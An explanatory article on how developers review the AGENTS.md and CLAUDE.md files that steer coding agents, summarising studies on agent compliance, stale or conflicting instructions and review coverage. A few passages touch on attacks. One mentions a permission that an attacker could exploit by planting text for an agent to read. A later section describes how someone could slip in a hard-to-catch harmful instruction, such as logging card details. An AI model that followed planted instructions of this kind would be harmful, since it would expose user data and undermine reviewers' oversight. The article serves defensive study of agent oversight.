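# How Carefully Developers Review the Instruction Files That Steer Coding Agents

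## What instruction files do and what it means to review them

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code in a repository with limited supervision. A repository is the shared store of a project's files and the history of every change to them. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot are among the best known agents. A developer gives the agent a task in plain language, such as "fix the rounding error in refunds", and the agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and uses "context" for everything the harness gives the model on a given call.

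A new session starts with little information about the project in the model's context. The model's general programming knowledge is extensive, but it doesn't include details such as a team's need for a local database to run its tests or its ban on a certain library. Developers supply these details in an instruction file, a text file in the repository with directions for any coding agent that works there. AGENTS.md is the name most tools share, while CLAUDE.md, GitHub's copilot-instructions.md and the older .cursorrules belong to particular products. The files use ordinary prose and bullet points to give build commands, naming conventions and things never to touch.

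### How the file reaches the agent

According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex loads instruction files once per run, before it starts work on the task. It reads the developer's personal file first, then goes from the top folder of the repository down to the folder where the developer launched it, taking at most one file from each folder. It joins the files in that order. Files nearer the launch folder take precedence because they come later in the combined text. Codex stops adding files when it reaches a size limit, 32 KiB by default.

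Claude Code does much the same with CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. Anthropic describes the contents as "context, not enforced configuration". The harness passes them to the model as a message, and the model tries to follow them, but compliance isn't guaranteed. A team that needs a guarantee has to write a hook instead, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each commit, regardless of what the model does.

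The rules for which files an agent loads can give an edit effects that aren't apparent from the edited lines. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the folder where it starts or in any folder above. Someone who adds a two-line CLAUDE.md at the top of the repository therefore makes Claude Code ignore a long AGENTS.md for every colleague who uses the default settings. A CLAUDE.md can also import other files, which can import more, up to four steps deep, so an edit to what looks like plain documentation may change what agents do.

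### From an edit to the next session

Here is a short invented file for an online shop written in JavaScript.

```
# AGENTS.md

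## Testing
- Run `npm test` before every commit.

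## Conventions
- Payment code lives in `services/payments/`.
- Ask before adding a new dependency.
- Never edit files in `migrations/` by hand.
```

Suppose `npm test` runs the shop's full test suite, which takes twenty minutes. A developer tired of waiting changes the command to `npm run test:unit`, which runs only the quick tests of single functions. The developer makes the edit on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared code alone, and then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can inspect and comment on before anyone merges it into the shared code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the aim is to catch problems before they reach the main branch and to keep a record of what changed and why. GitHub's *Pull requests* explains that a reviewer sees the discussion, the branch's history, the results of automated checks and the diff, which shows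 the lines added and removed. Here the diff shows one line removed and one added. On many projects, the developer who proposed a change can merge it without waiting for anyone.

Once the change is merged, the next agent that starts from the updated code gets the new line automatically, because Codex rebuilds its chain of instructions on every run. If the agent's task is to fix the rounding error, it corrects the function, runs `npm run test:unit`, sees every test pass and commits. It never runs the slower tests, which push a refund through the whole payment service, so it would not detect if the correction broke something there. The same thing happens in the next session, when another developer gives the agent another task.

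The edit may also have been sensible. Perhaps a server already runs the full suite on every pull request, so the twenty minutes per commit were wasted. A reviewer has to know whether this is true to judge the line, and the diff does not show it.

Some agents follow an edit to an instruction file before it is merged. In July 2026 GitHub (2026) changed Copilot code review, an AI reviewer that comments on pull requests, to read instruction files from the author's branch instead of the branch that would receive the change. GitHub did this so that teams could try out instructions without merging them, but it also means that an unreviewed edit to an instruction file can affect Copilot's review of that same edit.

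### How many projects have one

*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 public repositories, half from above the median number of GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) and half from below it. It found at least one instruction file in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half.

| Format | More popular | Less popular |
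|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | 50.0% | 31.6% |
| CLAUDE.md | 40.4% | 24.6% |
| Copilot instructions | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| .cursorrules | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| Any of these | 66.2% | 50.2% |

These figures are high partly because of where the sample came from. All 1,000 repositories are in AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted, so every project in it already used agents. Galster and colleagues started from a broader sample of 32,564 actively maintained projects, all created before 2024, with documented engineering practices. When they scanned those projects in early February 2026, they found some form of agent configuration in 2,853 of them, about 9%. That share has probably grown since, but the claim that most projects have an instruction file is true only of projects that use agents.

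Among the more popular repositories with any instruction file, 42.2% had files in two or more formats, and these files do not always match. Shanto and colleagues cite Dawarich, an application for recording location history, whose AGENTS.md prescribes Prettier for formatting JavaScript while its CLAUDE.md prescribes Biome. They compared 386 pairs of matching sections by hand and found that 16.1% diverged. The same file can also steer several products, so whoever approves an edit is often approving it for agents they have never run. Copilot's coding agent, for example, accepted AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md by August 2025, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025).

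### How far agents do what the file directs

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether agents follow individual instructions. The study matched 621 versions of instruction files from 268 public repositories to 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions, and the researchers kept the 6,552 that were explicit, prescribed something concrete and should leave evidence in the changed files. A second model wrote a small checking script for each one, and 2,053 instructions had both an acceptable script and at least one relevant commit to run it on.

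Agents complied with 54.4% of those instructions in every commit checked, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some. The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but almost no individual instruction had a rate near that average.

Small samples could account for some of the split, since half the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and a rule with one commit can only score 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. The scripts are a bigger concern, because only 71.3% of the 94 that the researchers read tested what the instruction prescribed. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file as a literal requirement, which tends to make a script fail every commit. Some of the "never" group therefore probably reflects faulty scripts rather than agents ignoring instructions. Other scripts passed commits by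 default, which makes compliance look higher than it was, and Voria and colleagues could not determine the net effect. They also could not observe what an agent would have done without the instruction.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) fills part of that last gap with a controlled experiment. It tested four pairings of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written instruction files. Each pairing attempted each task once with the developers' file, once with a model-generated file, and once with no file. The experiment also included 300 tasks from repositories without instruction files, which the agents attempted with and without a generated file. When an instruction file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned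 it. This difference overstates the effect of the mention alone, because projects that mention uv are also set up to use it. But agents did use more project-specific tools, run more tests and open more files when an instruction file was present than when it was removed.

Success rates changed little despite this activity. They rose by 2.4% on average with the developers' files, and with generated files they fell by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other. None of these differences was statistically significant. Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% and 23%, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found little improvement in results across 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks. The agents in those runs mostly failed at designing the code and connecting its parts, and no instruction file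 would have given them what they needed to do that. The models that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may follow instructions more closely or need them less.

Results are more mixed outside the laboratory. *Toward Instructions-as-Code* (Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) compared 148 projects before and after each adopted its first instruction file, using 15,549 pull requests by agents. The merge rate, or share of those pull requests that the project accepted, rose by at least 20% in 27.7% of the projects and fell by at least 20% in 26.35%. These are relative changes, so a move from 50% to 60% counts as a 20% rise. In the remaining 68 projects, the rate changed by less than 20% or not at all. It fell from 75% to about 35% at Azure's adx-mon and rose from about 43% to 65% at AutoGPT. The study doesn't show that the files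 caused these changes. It has no comparison group, and a project needed only five pull requests before adoption and five after to qualify. With only five, a single decision changes the merge rate by 20 percentage points. If the files had little effect on average and merge rates varied for other reasons, we would expect roughly this near-even split between rises and falls.

### What a bad line can do

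These experiments averaged results over whole files that people or models had written in good faith, and scored the agents on whether the resulting code passed its tests. A line that leads an agent to skip a slow test, add a needless dependency or print a password into a log could leave that score unchanged, so the results don't show that instruction files hardly matter or that nobody needs to review them carefully.

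The compliance figures suggest that agents will often ignore a faulty line. When one does take effect, it will probably do so in every session to which it applies, across everyone's tasks, and a reviewer has no good way of telling in advance which lines agents will follow. Real cases range from annoying to dangerous. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, cite an AGENTS.md rule that directed agents to build with a version of Go that did not yet exist. They also cite a permission file that let agents run a shell tool with a particular option. A maintainer warned that an attacker could exploit this option by planting text for the agent to read.

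### Why code has an oracle and an instruction mostly has none

In software testing, an oracle is an automatic way to tell whether a change is correct. Code has several imperfect oracles. If a developer changes a function so that it returns text where the rest of the program expects a number, a compiler or type checker may reject the change, and if it doesn't, a test may fail. Much of the worst code is therefore stopped before human review or is already flagged as failing when a reviewer sees it.

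Yang and colleagues point out that no automatic check settles whether an instruction is true, necessary, current or safe. In the invented shop, the pull request that swaps `npm test` for `npm run test:unit` will pass every automated check, because the checks test the shop's code, which has not changed.

A script can check parts of an instruction, such as whether a path exists or a command runs. But both of the shop's test commands run, so a script would not catch the fault, if it is one, of choosing the quicker. Developers could also run agents on a set of tasks with the old file and the new one and compare their behaviour, but this would take many runs. Khatri's 288 runs, which compared different ways of supplying the instructions as a whole, were only enough to rule out effects on correctness larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. The effect of one line would usually be too small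 to distinguish from noise.

Waiting to see what happens after the merge is not much better. Voria and colleagues had to drop clear instructions such as "Run the linter" (a linter is a program that flags suspect code) because the finished files don't show whether the agent obeyed. Only 189 of 767 clear and concrete instructions on building and running software left anything to check. The shop's edited line is an instruction of this kind.

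### What counts as oversight

Oversight of instruction files therefore depends on people. It means that someone other than the author can notice a faulty instruction and stop it before agents act on it.

This standard is stricter than just having a review step. A colleague who reads the shop's diff without knowing that the unit tests skip the payment service cannot notice the fault. A colleague who knows this and objects still cannot stop the change if the author is free to merge it anyway. If the team merges the line on Monday and someone spots the problem on Friday, reverting it still helps, but four days of sessions have already run on it. The standard can only protect the shared code, because an author who runs an agent on their own branch is already using the new line before anyone else has seen it.

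A recorded approval is weak evidence that the review met the standard. Yang and colleagues found a comment evaluating the instruction change in only 27.6% of the pull requests they studied. Some of the rest must have had a careful reader who found nothing wrong, but that reader leaves the same record as someone who never opened the file.

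## Deciding what a review should catch

Researchers need a list of faults to measure what share of them reviewers find. For code, much of that list comes from bug reports and failed tests. Instruction files rarely lead to either, so researchers have had to collect reviewers' objections and experienced users' advice on what to avoid. A few have also compared the files with the code they describe.

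### What reviewers object to

Yang and colleagues sorted the review comments in their sample of 2,870 pull requests into 16 concerns. Two of the researchers read about 300 pull requests and named the concerns they found until the list stopped changing. They then applied the list to the rest without seeing who had written each comment. They could assign up to two concerns to each comment.

| Group | Concern | What the reviewer questions | Times raised |
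|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Structure and formatting | Spelling, grammar or layout | 489 |
| Correctness | Executability | A command, path or link that won't work as written | 311 |
| Correctness | Consistency | A conflict with another rule, a project file or the rule's own example | 359 |
| Correctness | Factual accuracy | A false statement about the project or its tools | 262 |
| Correctness | Stale content | Something that used to be right | 78 |
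| Correctness | Hallucinated content | A file, command or practice that never existed | 46 |
| Coverage | Conciseness | Valid content that is wordy or duplicated | 103 |
| Coverage | Specificity | A rule too vague for an agent to act on | 201 |
| Coverage | Completeness | A missing rule, command, prerequisite or example | 775 |
| Efficacy | Discoverability | Whether agents will find and load the rule | 140 |
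| Efficacy | Wrong mechanism | Prose doing the job of a linter, hook or automatic check | 23 |
| Efficacy | Security | Exposed secrets, broad permissions or other unsafe behaviour | 79 |
| Warrant | Scope and placement | Good content in the wrong file or folder | 111 |
| Warrant | Audience fit | Content for human maintainers, not agents | 39 |
| Warrant | Triviality | Content too obvious or empty to help | 159 |
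| Warrant | Overreach | Whether the rule or file should exist at all | 109 |

Five of these have no equivalent in earlier lists for reviewing code, documentation or prompts: hallucinated content, discoverability, audience fit, triviality and overreach. At PrivateBin, a text-sharing tool, a reviewer noticed that the new file described a `public` directory the repository didn't have, and guessed that the description came from the project's advice on securing a server. A reviewer at Pipelex wanted a rule to load on demand rather than in every session. At Jitsi Meet, a video-calling application, a reviewer objected that a passage just listed dependencies. A reviewer at Quarkus, a Java framework, asked whether the project wanted AIs to use a feature called `onlyIf` at all.

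Some of the older concerns also look different in an instruction file. A LangChain maintainer objected to using Copilot for a job that a linter already did. At Langfuse, someone proposed letting Claude run any `cat` command, which prints a file's contents. A reviewer pointed out that Claude might print `.env`, where developers often keep passwords, and so send its contents to the model.

Reviewers' objections don't always identify real faults. Yang and colleagues checked 1,987 comments by human reviewers and rejected only 25 as mistaken. But their strongest evidence that a comment was right was that the pull request's author later changed the text, and authors sometimes accept a suggestion just to get a pull request merged. The check is therefore better evidence that authors found the objections reasonable than that agents would have made mistakes without them. The labels are also less reliable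 towards the bottom of the table. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the coders scored 0.92 on whether a comment raised any concern and averaged 0.72 on which one, with lower scores for a few concerns that depend heavily on judgement.

The bigger limitation is that the last column counts only the faults that reviewers noticed. Completeness may lead because reviewers can easily think of something to add. Staleness came up only 78 times, but it may be undercounted because reviewers have to know that something has changed before they can object. Measuring how common each fault is would require checking the files themselves.

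### What the files contain

Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, looked for six configuration smells in 39 AGENTS.md and 61 CLAUDE.md files from 100 popular repositories. A configuration smell is a recurring pattern that suggests a problem without proving one. The researchers took the six smells from 14 articles, some by companies such as Anthropic and GitHub and others by individual developers. One of the smells involves skill files, which hold instructions for a particular kind of task and are loaded by an agent only when it needs them.

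| Smell | Meaning | Files flagged | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Repeats rules that a linter or formatter enforces | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | 200 lines or more | 42 | not applicable |
| Skill leakage | Holds specialised instructions that belong in a skill file | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Contains rules that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
| Init fossilization | Nobody has edited the file since its creation | 24 | not applicable |
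| Blind reference | Points to a document without explaining why to read it | 16 | 14 |

The researchers detected bloat by counting lines and init fossilization by counting commits. For the other four smells, they gave a language model a separate prompt for each, and the first author checked everything it flagged. The headline rates of 62% for lint leakage and 35% for skill leakage were calculated before that check, so the corrected rates of 58% and 29% are safer to use. Even these could be too low, because the first author did not check the files the model did not flag.

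The study flagged at least one smell in 91 of the 100 files, but I don't think that means 91% of files cause agents to make mistakes. One smell is exceeding a line limit based on Anthropic's advice. Another is having only a single commit, but such a file may have been right the first time. The file for Google's adk-python, a kit for building agents, had a section on details like two-space indentation, which does little harm beyond taking up room in the model's context. The file for Inkline, a library of interface components, has a real contradiction, with one line putting new components in `packages/ui/components` and another putting them in `packages/components`.

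Bloat is also hard for a reviewer to catch. According to *Agent READMEs* (2025), instruction files grow through frequent small additions. Each addition can be sensible, and the diff shows only the latest one.

### Files that disagree

Instructions that look fine on their own can also conflict across two files. In Dawarich, AGENTS.md has a Prettier command that reports bad formatting without changing anything, while CLAUDE.md has a Biome command that rewrites the files. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, so its work will fail the check that other agents run wherever the two formatters disagree.

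Shanto and colleagues found no outright contradictions among the 16.1% of matched pairs that diverged, but they counted only instructions that an agent could not follow together. Instructions to use two different formatters did not count, because an agent could run both. Some of the divergence is probably deliberate, since only 48.2% of all the matched pairs applied to the same part of the repository. A website and its server, for example, may need different test commands.

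A reviewer comparing AGENTS.md with CLAUDE.md can't rely on their headings. Where the two files sat side by side, the median overlap in topics was 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overlap in headings was only 0.27. For example, one file might have "Running tests" where the other has "Test commands".

Many projects avoid the problem by keeping the text in one place. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026 and found 2,388 with both files at the top level. About a quarter of those (598) kept separate content in each file, and in most of the others, one file pointed to the other.

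### Files nobody updates

In Shanto and colleagues' sample of 448 files with a recorded history, 40.4% had only one recorded modification. That history covers pull requests in a single dataset, so it misses edits made outside those pull requests. Other studies' estimates of neglect vary widely. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that developers at 27 commercial organisations never modified 73.8% of AI configuration files after committing them, though that count includes agent definitions and reusable commands as well as instruction files. Zarzycki found no later edits in 18.2% of popular projects, where an edit to either AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md was enough to count. Popular open-source projects may well get more attention than private ones.

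An old file can still be correct, so it is better to check its contents than its age. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 statements about the locations of files and folders against the code. They estimate that 2.2% were wrong, similar to the rate for READMEs, the introductory documents written for people. Problems were much more common with rules about which parts of the code may use which others. The existing code already broke 33 of 184 such rules (18%) on the day they were written.

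Ghimire and Damian estimate that 56% of the wrong locations were wrong from the start and 44% went stale later. A careful reviewer may catch the first group when the lines are added. The second group appears when someone moves a folder without updating the instruction file. There is then no instruction edit to review, so whoever reviews the code change is best placed to notice. Developers fixed 61% of stale locations, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days at the time of the study. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched for a wider range of stale references, including functions and libraries, and flagged at least one in 23.0% of 356 repositories. One of them checked 50 of the flagged references by hand and found that 32 were actually stale.

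Reviewers also seem to miss stale lines when they review later edits to the file. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real stale lines that had survived 2, 13 and 4 later edits. One was a test command in pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code, that still named the tests' old folder. Agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its own fix ran no tests, but the shell reported success. The agents recovered and fixed nearly every bug, but none edited the instruction file in any of the 732 runs across the three cases and their corrected versions.

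Stale lines can do more damage than that. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects whose instruction files specified different conventions from those in the code. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. The projects were artificial and had several conflicts each, so I wouldn't expect the same rate in ordinary work. Still, a stale line can waste a couple of commands or break a program, and a count of faults caught treats the two alike.

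### Ten lines to review

Suppose someone at the online shop from the previous section proposes these additions to AGENTS.md.

```
 1  + - Payment tests live in `test/payments/`.
 2  + - Use Node 20.
 3  + - Indent with two spaces.
 4  + - `npm run test:unit` covers refunds.
 5  + - Store prices as decimal numbers.
 6  + - Start the database before running tests.
 7  + - If a refund fails, log the whole request.
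 8  + - Write clean, maintainable code.
 9  + - Ask before changing `services/payments/`.
10  + - Run `npm run lint` before opening a pull request.
```

Line 10 is fine. The other nine each have a fault, which is a far higher density than in any real file.

| Line | What is wrong | Label | What it takes to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The folder is `tests/payments/` | Executability | A program |
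| 2 | `package.json` requires Node 24 | Consistency | A program |
| 3 | The formatter already does this | Lint leakage | A program |
| 4 | Only the full suite tests refunds | Factual accuracy | Project knowledge |
| 5 | The shop switched to whole cents last year | Stale content | Project knowledge |
| 6 | The tests also need sample data | Completeness | Project knowledge |
| 7 | The request contains card details | Security | Project knowledge |
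| 8 | It gives the agent nothing to act on | Triviality | Judgement about whether the rule should exist |
| 9 | Agents would stop for permission on every payment task | Overreach | Judgement about whether the rule should exist |

A program can catch the first three by comparing the line with something else in the repository. A person may need to check its results, since many apparent errors are harmless. When Ghimire and Damian read a sample of the missing paths their program had reported, only 42% were real errors. The others included placeholders and folders that the software creates when it runs.

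A program could probably also detect that line 5 conflicts with the code, which stores cents, but it couldn't tell whether the line is out of date or the team has decided to switch back. Ghimire and Damian found a project with the rule "Do not import MUI; we are actively removing it", where MUI is a library of interface components. The code contained 132 imports of MUI when the rule was written. The second half of the rule explains that it is a goal for new code. Another project banned `encoding/json` from its business code, which already imported it in 107 places. That example gives no such explanation, so a reviewer would have to know the project or ask.

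Lines 8 and 9 are harder to judge because no fact about the shop settles whether to keep them. Line 8 is general programming advice, which Jiang and Nam (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, found in 65% of 401 repositories with rules for the Cursor editor. One of their examples is "Maintain module separation of concerns", and they remark that any experienced developer already knows such things. One maintainer might delete line 8 and another might leave it in as harmless. Line 9 could be a good rule if agents had recently broken refunds. A short reason would help the reviewer decide, but Zarzycki found that 74.0% of directives come without one.

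The 16 concerns can be sorted in roughly the same way. Programs could check formatting, executability and consistency. The warrant group and wrong mechanism need judgement, and everything else needs project knowledge. On that split, programs could in principle have handled about 35% of the concerns in Yang and colleagues' table, while 51% needed project knowledge and 13% needed judgement. Those totals include AI reviewers, who comment on formatting far more often than people do. For human reviewers alone, the shares are about 16%, 64% and 20%. The boundaries are blurry, since a program can find some hallucinated paths and some inconsistencies need a person, but most of what human reviewers contribute seems to depend on knowing the project.

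A detection rate is harder to interpret when reviewers can disagree about what counts as a fault. Everyone can agree on whether a reviewer found the fault in line 1, but somebody first has to decide that line 9 is a fault, and a reviewer who approves it may disagree with that decision.

### Honest mistakes and tampering

So far I have assumed that the author meant well, and nearly all the evidence is about authors who did. Only 79 of the roughly 3,300 concerns that reviewers raised were about security. In the Langfuse comment, which is typical of the examples, the reviewer worries about what a careless permission would allow. An outsider might exploit such a permission later, but the author who wrote it made an honest mistake.

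Somebody who plants a bad instruction on purpose can choose one that is hard to catch. They would have no reason to write line 1, which a program would flag. They would more likely write something like line 7, especially with a plausible reason attached, such as "so that support staff can trace refunds". To object, a reviewer would have to know that the request contains card details and who can read the logs. The attacker can also wait for a busy week, or put the line in a large pull request about something else. Reviewers therefore probably catch tampering less often than honest mistakes, but none of these studies measured the difference.

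## Checking whether edits reach a reviewer

Reviewers can catch a fault in an edit only if they read the edit. Researchers outside a project can't observe that reading, so they count the comments reviewers leave. The largest count for instruction files comes from Yang and colleagues, whose study also produced the list of 16 concerns. The meaning of their count depends a good deal on how they built their sample.

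### How the study worked

The researchers searched the April 2026 copy of World of Code, an archive of public repositories' histories, for commits (saved changes to a project) that modified files such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, .cursorrules or SKILL.md. They found about 460,000. They then used a public log of GitHub activity to match these commits to pull requests, which can each contain one commit or dozens. After they kept only repositories with more than 100 stars, 3,765 candidates remained.

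Each candidate pull request then had to meet three more conditions: GitHub still held its files, reviews and comments; the researchers could reconstruct the instruction files as reviewers had seen them; and an account other than the author's had left at least one comment. This left 2,870 pull requests from 2,246 repositories. Most of these projects have enough people to review each other's work, since the median repository had 56 contributors and organisations owned about three quarters of the repositories. Pull requests did not have to be merged, so some of the edits may never have taken effect.

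A program sorted the reviewers' accounts into people, AI reviewers and other automatic tools. It was right for 95.3% of the 300 accounts that two researchers had labelled by hand.

The researchers next identified which comments were about the instruction file. Accounts other than the pull request authors' had left 23,651 comments, and two rules classified 91.8% of them. A comment counted if it was attached to a line of the instruction file, or if it was a bare approval such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me") on a pull request that changed only instruction files. The researchers read the other 8.2% themselves and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.63 where 1 is perfect agreement. In total, 4,789 comments, about a fifth, were about the instruction file.

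In the last step, the researchers labelled a comment substantive if it raised at least one of the 16 concerns and hollow if it raised none. The hollow label covers bare approvals and summaries of the change.

### Where pull requests drop out

| Furthest point reached | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effective review | 721 | 25.1% |
| Comments, but none on the instruction file | 949 | 33.1% |
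| Only hollow comments on the instruction file | 408 | 14.2% |
| At least one substantive comment on it | 792 | 27.6% |

Yang and colleagues point out that the 949 would count as reviewed by the standard of earlier work on shallow review. That would put coverage at 75%, although only 42% of the pull requests drew any comment on the instruction file.

The 949 probably include some edits that a reviewer read. Suppose a colleague at the online shop reads every line of a pull request that changes both the refund code and AGENTS.md, finds nothing wrong and writes "LGTM". Neither rule would count that approval as a comment on the instruction file, though it would have counted if the pull request had changed only AGENTS.md.

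Splitting the sample by who commented gives a less favourable picture of human review.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Any comment on the instruction file | Substantive comment on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 717 | 0 | 0 |
| Only automatic tools | 257 | 6 | 3 |
| Only AI reviewers | 484 | 337 | 194 |
| Only people | 882 | 411 | 242 |
| People and AI reviewers | 530 | 446 | 353 |

A person commented on 1,412 of the pull requests, just under half, but often about something other than the instruction file. The headline figure of 27.6% also includes 194 pull requests where only AI reviewers made substantive comments, and an unknown number of the 353 where both people and AI reviewers took part.

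The study doesn't report the share of pull requests that received a substantive comment from a person, but its other numbers allow a fairly close estimate. After checking the substantive comments by people, the researchers kept 1,962, from 468 pull requests, and rejected 25, which could have come from at most 25 more. So between 468 and 493 pull requests, or 16% to 17% of the sample, received a substantive comment on the instruction file from a person. That range is a better starting point for judging human oversight than 27.6%.

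Human review looks fairly thorough when one counts comments, but less so when one counts pull requests. Of the 2,687 comments people left on instruction files, 73.9% were substantive and 18.9% were rubber-stamp approvals. But of the 411 pull requests where only people reviewed and at least one of them commented on the instruction file, 169 (41%) drew no substantive comments. The counts differ because a reviewer with objections tends to leave several comments (about four per pull request here), while a reviewer who approves leaves one.

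Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that 71.9% of pull requests had no substantive review, but subtracting the 792 that did from the total of 2,870 leaves 2,078, or 72.4%. The paper doesn't explain this difference of about 14 pull requests. It also gives both 717 and 721 as the number with no effective review. These discrepancies are too small to matter. A bigger problem is that the paper defines "no effective review" as no comment from a person or an AI reviewer, but leaves out the 257 pull requests where only automatic tools commented. Adding those to the 717 gives 974, so about 34% had no review from a person or an AI reviewer, not 25%.

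### What the counts miss

Requiring at least one comment probably makes coverage look better than it is, because it excludes pull requests that nobody commented on. Yang and colleagues dropped 895 candidates in all and don't say how many failed this requirement. If all 895 had no comments, the share with a substantive comment would fall from 27.6% to 21%, and the share with one from a person would fall to about 13%. The 717 pull requests in the "nobody" row were included because Yang and colleagues discounted bot messages about skipped or failed reviews only after applying the requirement.

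The paper's sample must be missing most edits, even though the paper calls it a census. It has 1.3 pull requests per repository, while Zarzycki counted 106,279 commits to instruction files in about 6,000 projects, or roughly 18 per project. Zarzycki's projects are more popular, and several commits can share a pull request, but neither seems likely to explain so large a gap. It is not known whether the missing edits got more review than the sampled ones or less.

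However, the share of edits that somebody read is higher than 16%, possibly much higher, because some reading leaves no record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of pull requests by coding agents, notes that maintainers may inspect a change without commenting. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) adds that some review happens off the platform, as when two colleagues discuss an edit on a call.

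Comments are a poor measure of whether a reviewer read an edit, but a somewhat better measure of whether they objected to it. Silence matters more when the edit is faulty, because a reviewer who notices a bad test command and says nothing hasn't stopped it, unless they fixed it themselves or told the author some other way.

### What makes these edits hard to review

Of the 2,870 instruction edits, 1,979 (69%) were ride-along changes, meaning they arrived in a pull request that also changed other files. The median ride-along came with four other files. Of the ride-alongs, 68.7% also changed code, 58.2% documentation and 51.0% configuration. A few were very large, and the largest changed 1.34 million lines.

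At the online shop, the developer who is tired of waiting for tests might change the test command in AGENTS.md while fixing the rounding error. The reviewer opens a pull request called "Fix rounding in refunds" and sees two files of payment code, two test files and one changed line of AGENTS.md. Customers will notice mistakes in the code, so it is natural for the reviewer to spend the time there. The 949 pull requests with comments only on other things fit this explanation, but Yang and colleagues don't compare ride-alongs with edits that arrived alone. That comparison would also need care, because their rule counts a bare approval as review for standalone edits but not for ride-alongs.

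How often instruction files are changed alongside other files seems to depend on the format. Shanto and colleagues found that 84.5% of changes to CLAUDE.md came with changes to other kinds of file, but 52.5% of changes to AGENTS.md were standalone updates. They analysed individual edits within 943 pull requests from a dataset of agents' work, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the 69%.

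Editing an instruction file alongside the related code also has an advantage. If a developer moves the payment tests and corrects their location in AGENTS.md in the same pull request, the reviewer can see why the line changed. Most of the repairs that Ghimire and Damian counted were made this way, so requiring a separate pull request for every instruction edit would remove that context and might discourage developers from making the repairs at all.

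Another difficulty is that 1,925 pull requests (67.1%) only added instruction text. This count includes pull requests that add lines to an existing AGENTS.md, so the paper overstates its case when it describes them as new files with no earlier version to compare. New files made up 72.4% of the 5,475 changed instruction files in the sample, but old files keep growing too. Of the 100 later commits that *Agent READMEs* examined, 66 added instructions.

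A reviewer of a new instruction file has to check every statement against the project, and the median project's instructions run to 818 words by Zarzycki's count. When someone adds three lines to an existing file, the reviewer has an earlier version to compare against, but the diff shows only a few lines on either side of the change, so it won't show a contradictory rule 200 lines further up.

AI authorship may also make review less effective. Yang and colleagues found explicit signs of AI involvement in 963 pull requests, about a third:

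- 403 declared that an AI tool had generated them
- 368 came from an AI agent or bot
- 192 had an author who mentioned using AI, for example by calling the change "vibe-coded"

This count misses authors who don't mention AI, so the true share is probably higher. But the label applies to the whole pull request, and in a ride-along the AI may have written the code while a person wrote the instruction. Zarzycki found AI markers on 24.5% of commits to instruction files, but warns that a marker doesn't show which text the agent wrote.

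When AI writes an instruction file, the reviewer may be the first person to read it closely. A developer who runs Claude Code's `/init` command gets a complete draft in a minute or so and can propose it without checking each line. At least 11.5% of instruction sets in Zarzycki's census still had that command's standard opening line. When an agent opens a pull request under its own account, the developer who gave it the task can comment and count as a "non-author" reviewer, though they are hardly independent of the change.

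None of this shows that AI-written edits get less human review. The paper's introduction reports that 78% of AI-authored changes "still pull a human in", but that figure comes from only 139 pull requests, all of which already had comments on the instruction file from both people and AI reviewers. The 78% are the 109 in which a person raised a concern that the AI reviewer had missed, so the figure doesn't measure how often people look at AI-written edits. A more useful figure is that 148 of the 2,675 pull requests with both labels (5.5%) had an AI author and only AI reviewers.

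### A smaller count by hand

Dos Santos and colleagues got a much lower number. To find examples of configuration smells, they collected all 760 commits to the 100 files in their dataset and traced them to 383 pull requests. They read the conversations and discarded any in which nobody replied to the opening description, only bots took part, people talked only to bots, or nobody discussed the instruction file. That left 17 of the 383 (4.4%). Two of those were about a problem with the configuration, and both problems were already on the researchers' list. One of the two was about cutting an AGENTS.md file from 598 lines to 149.

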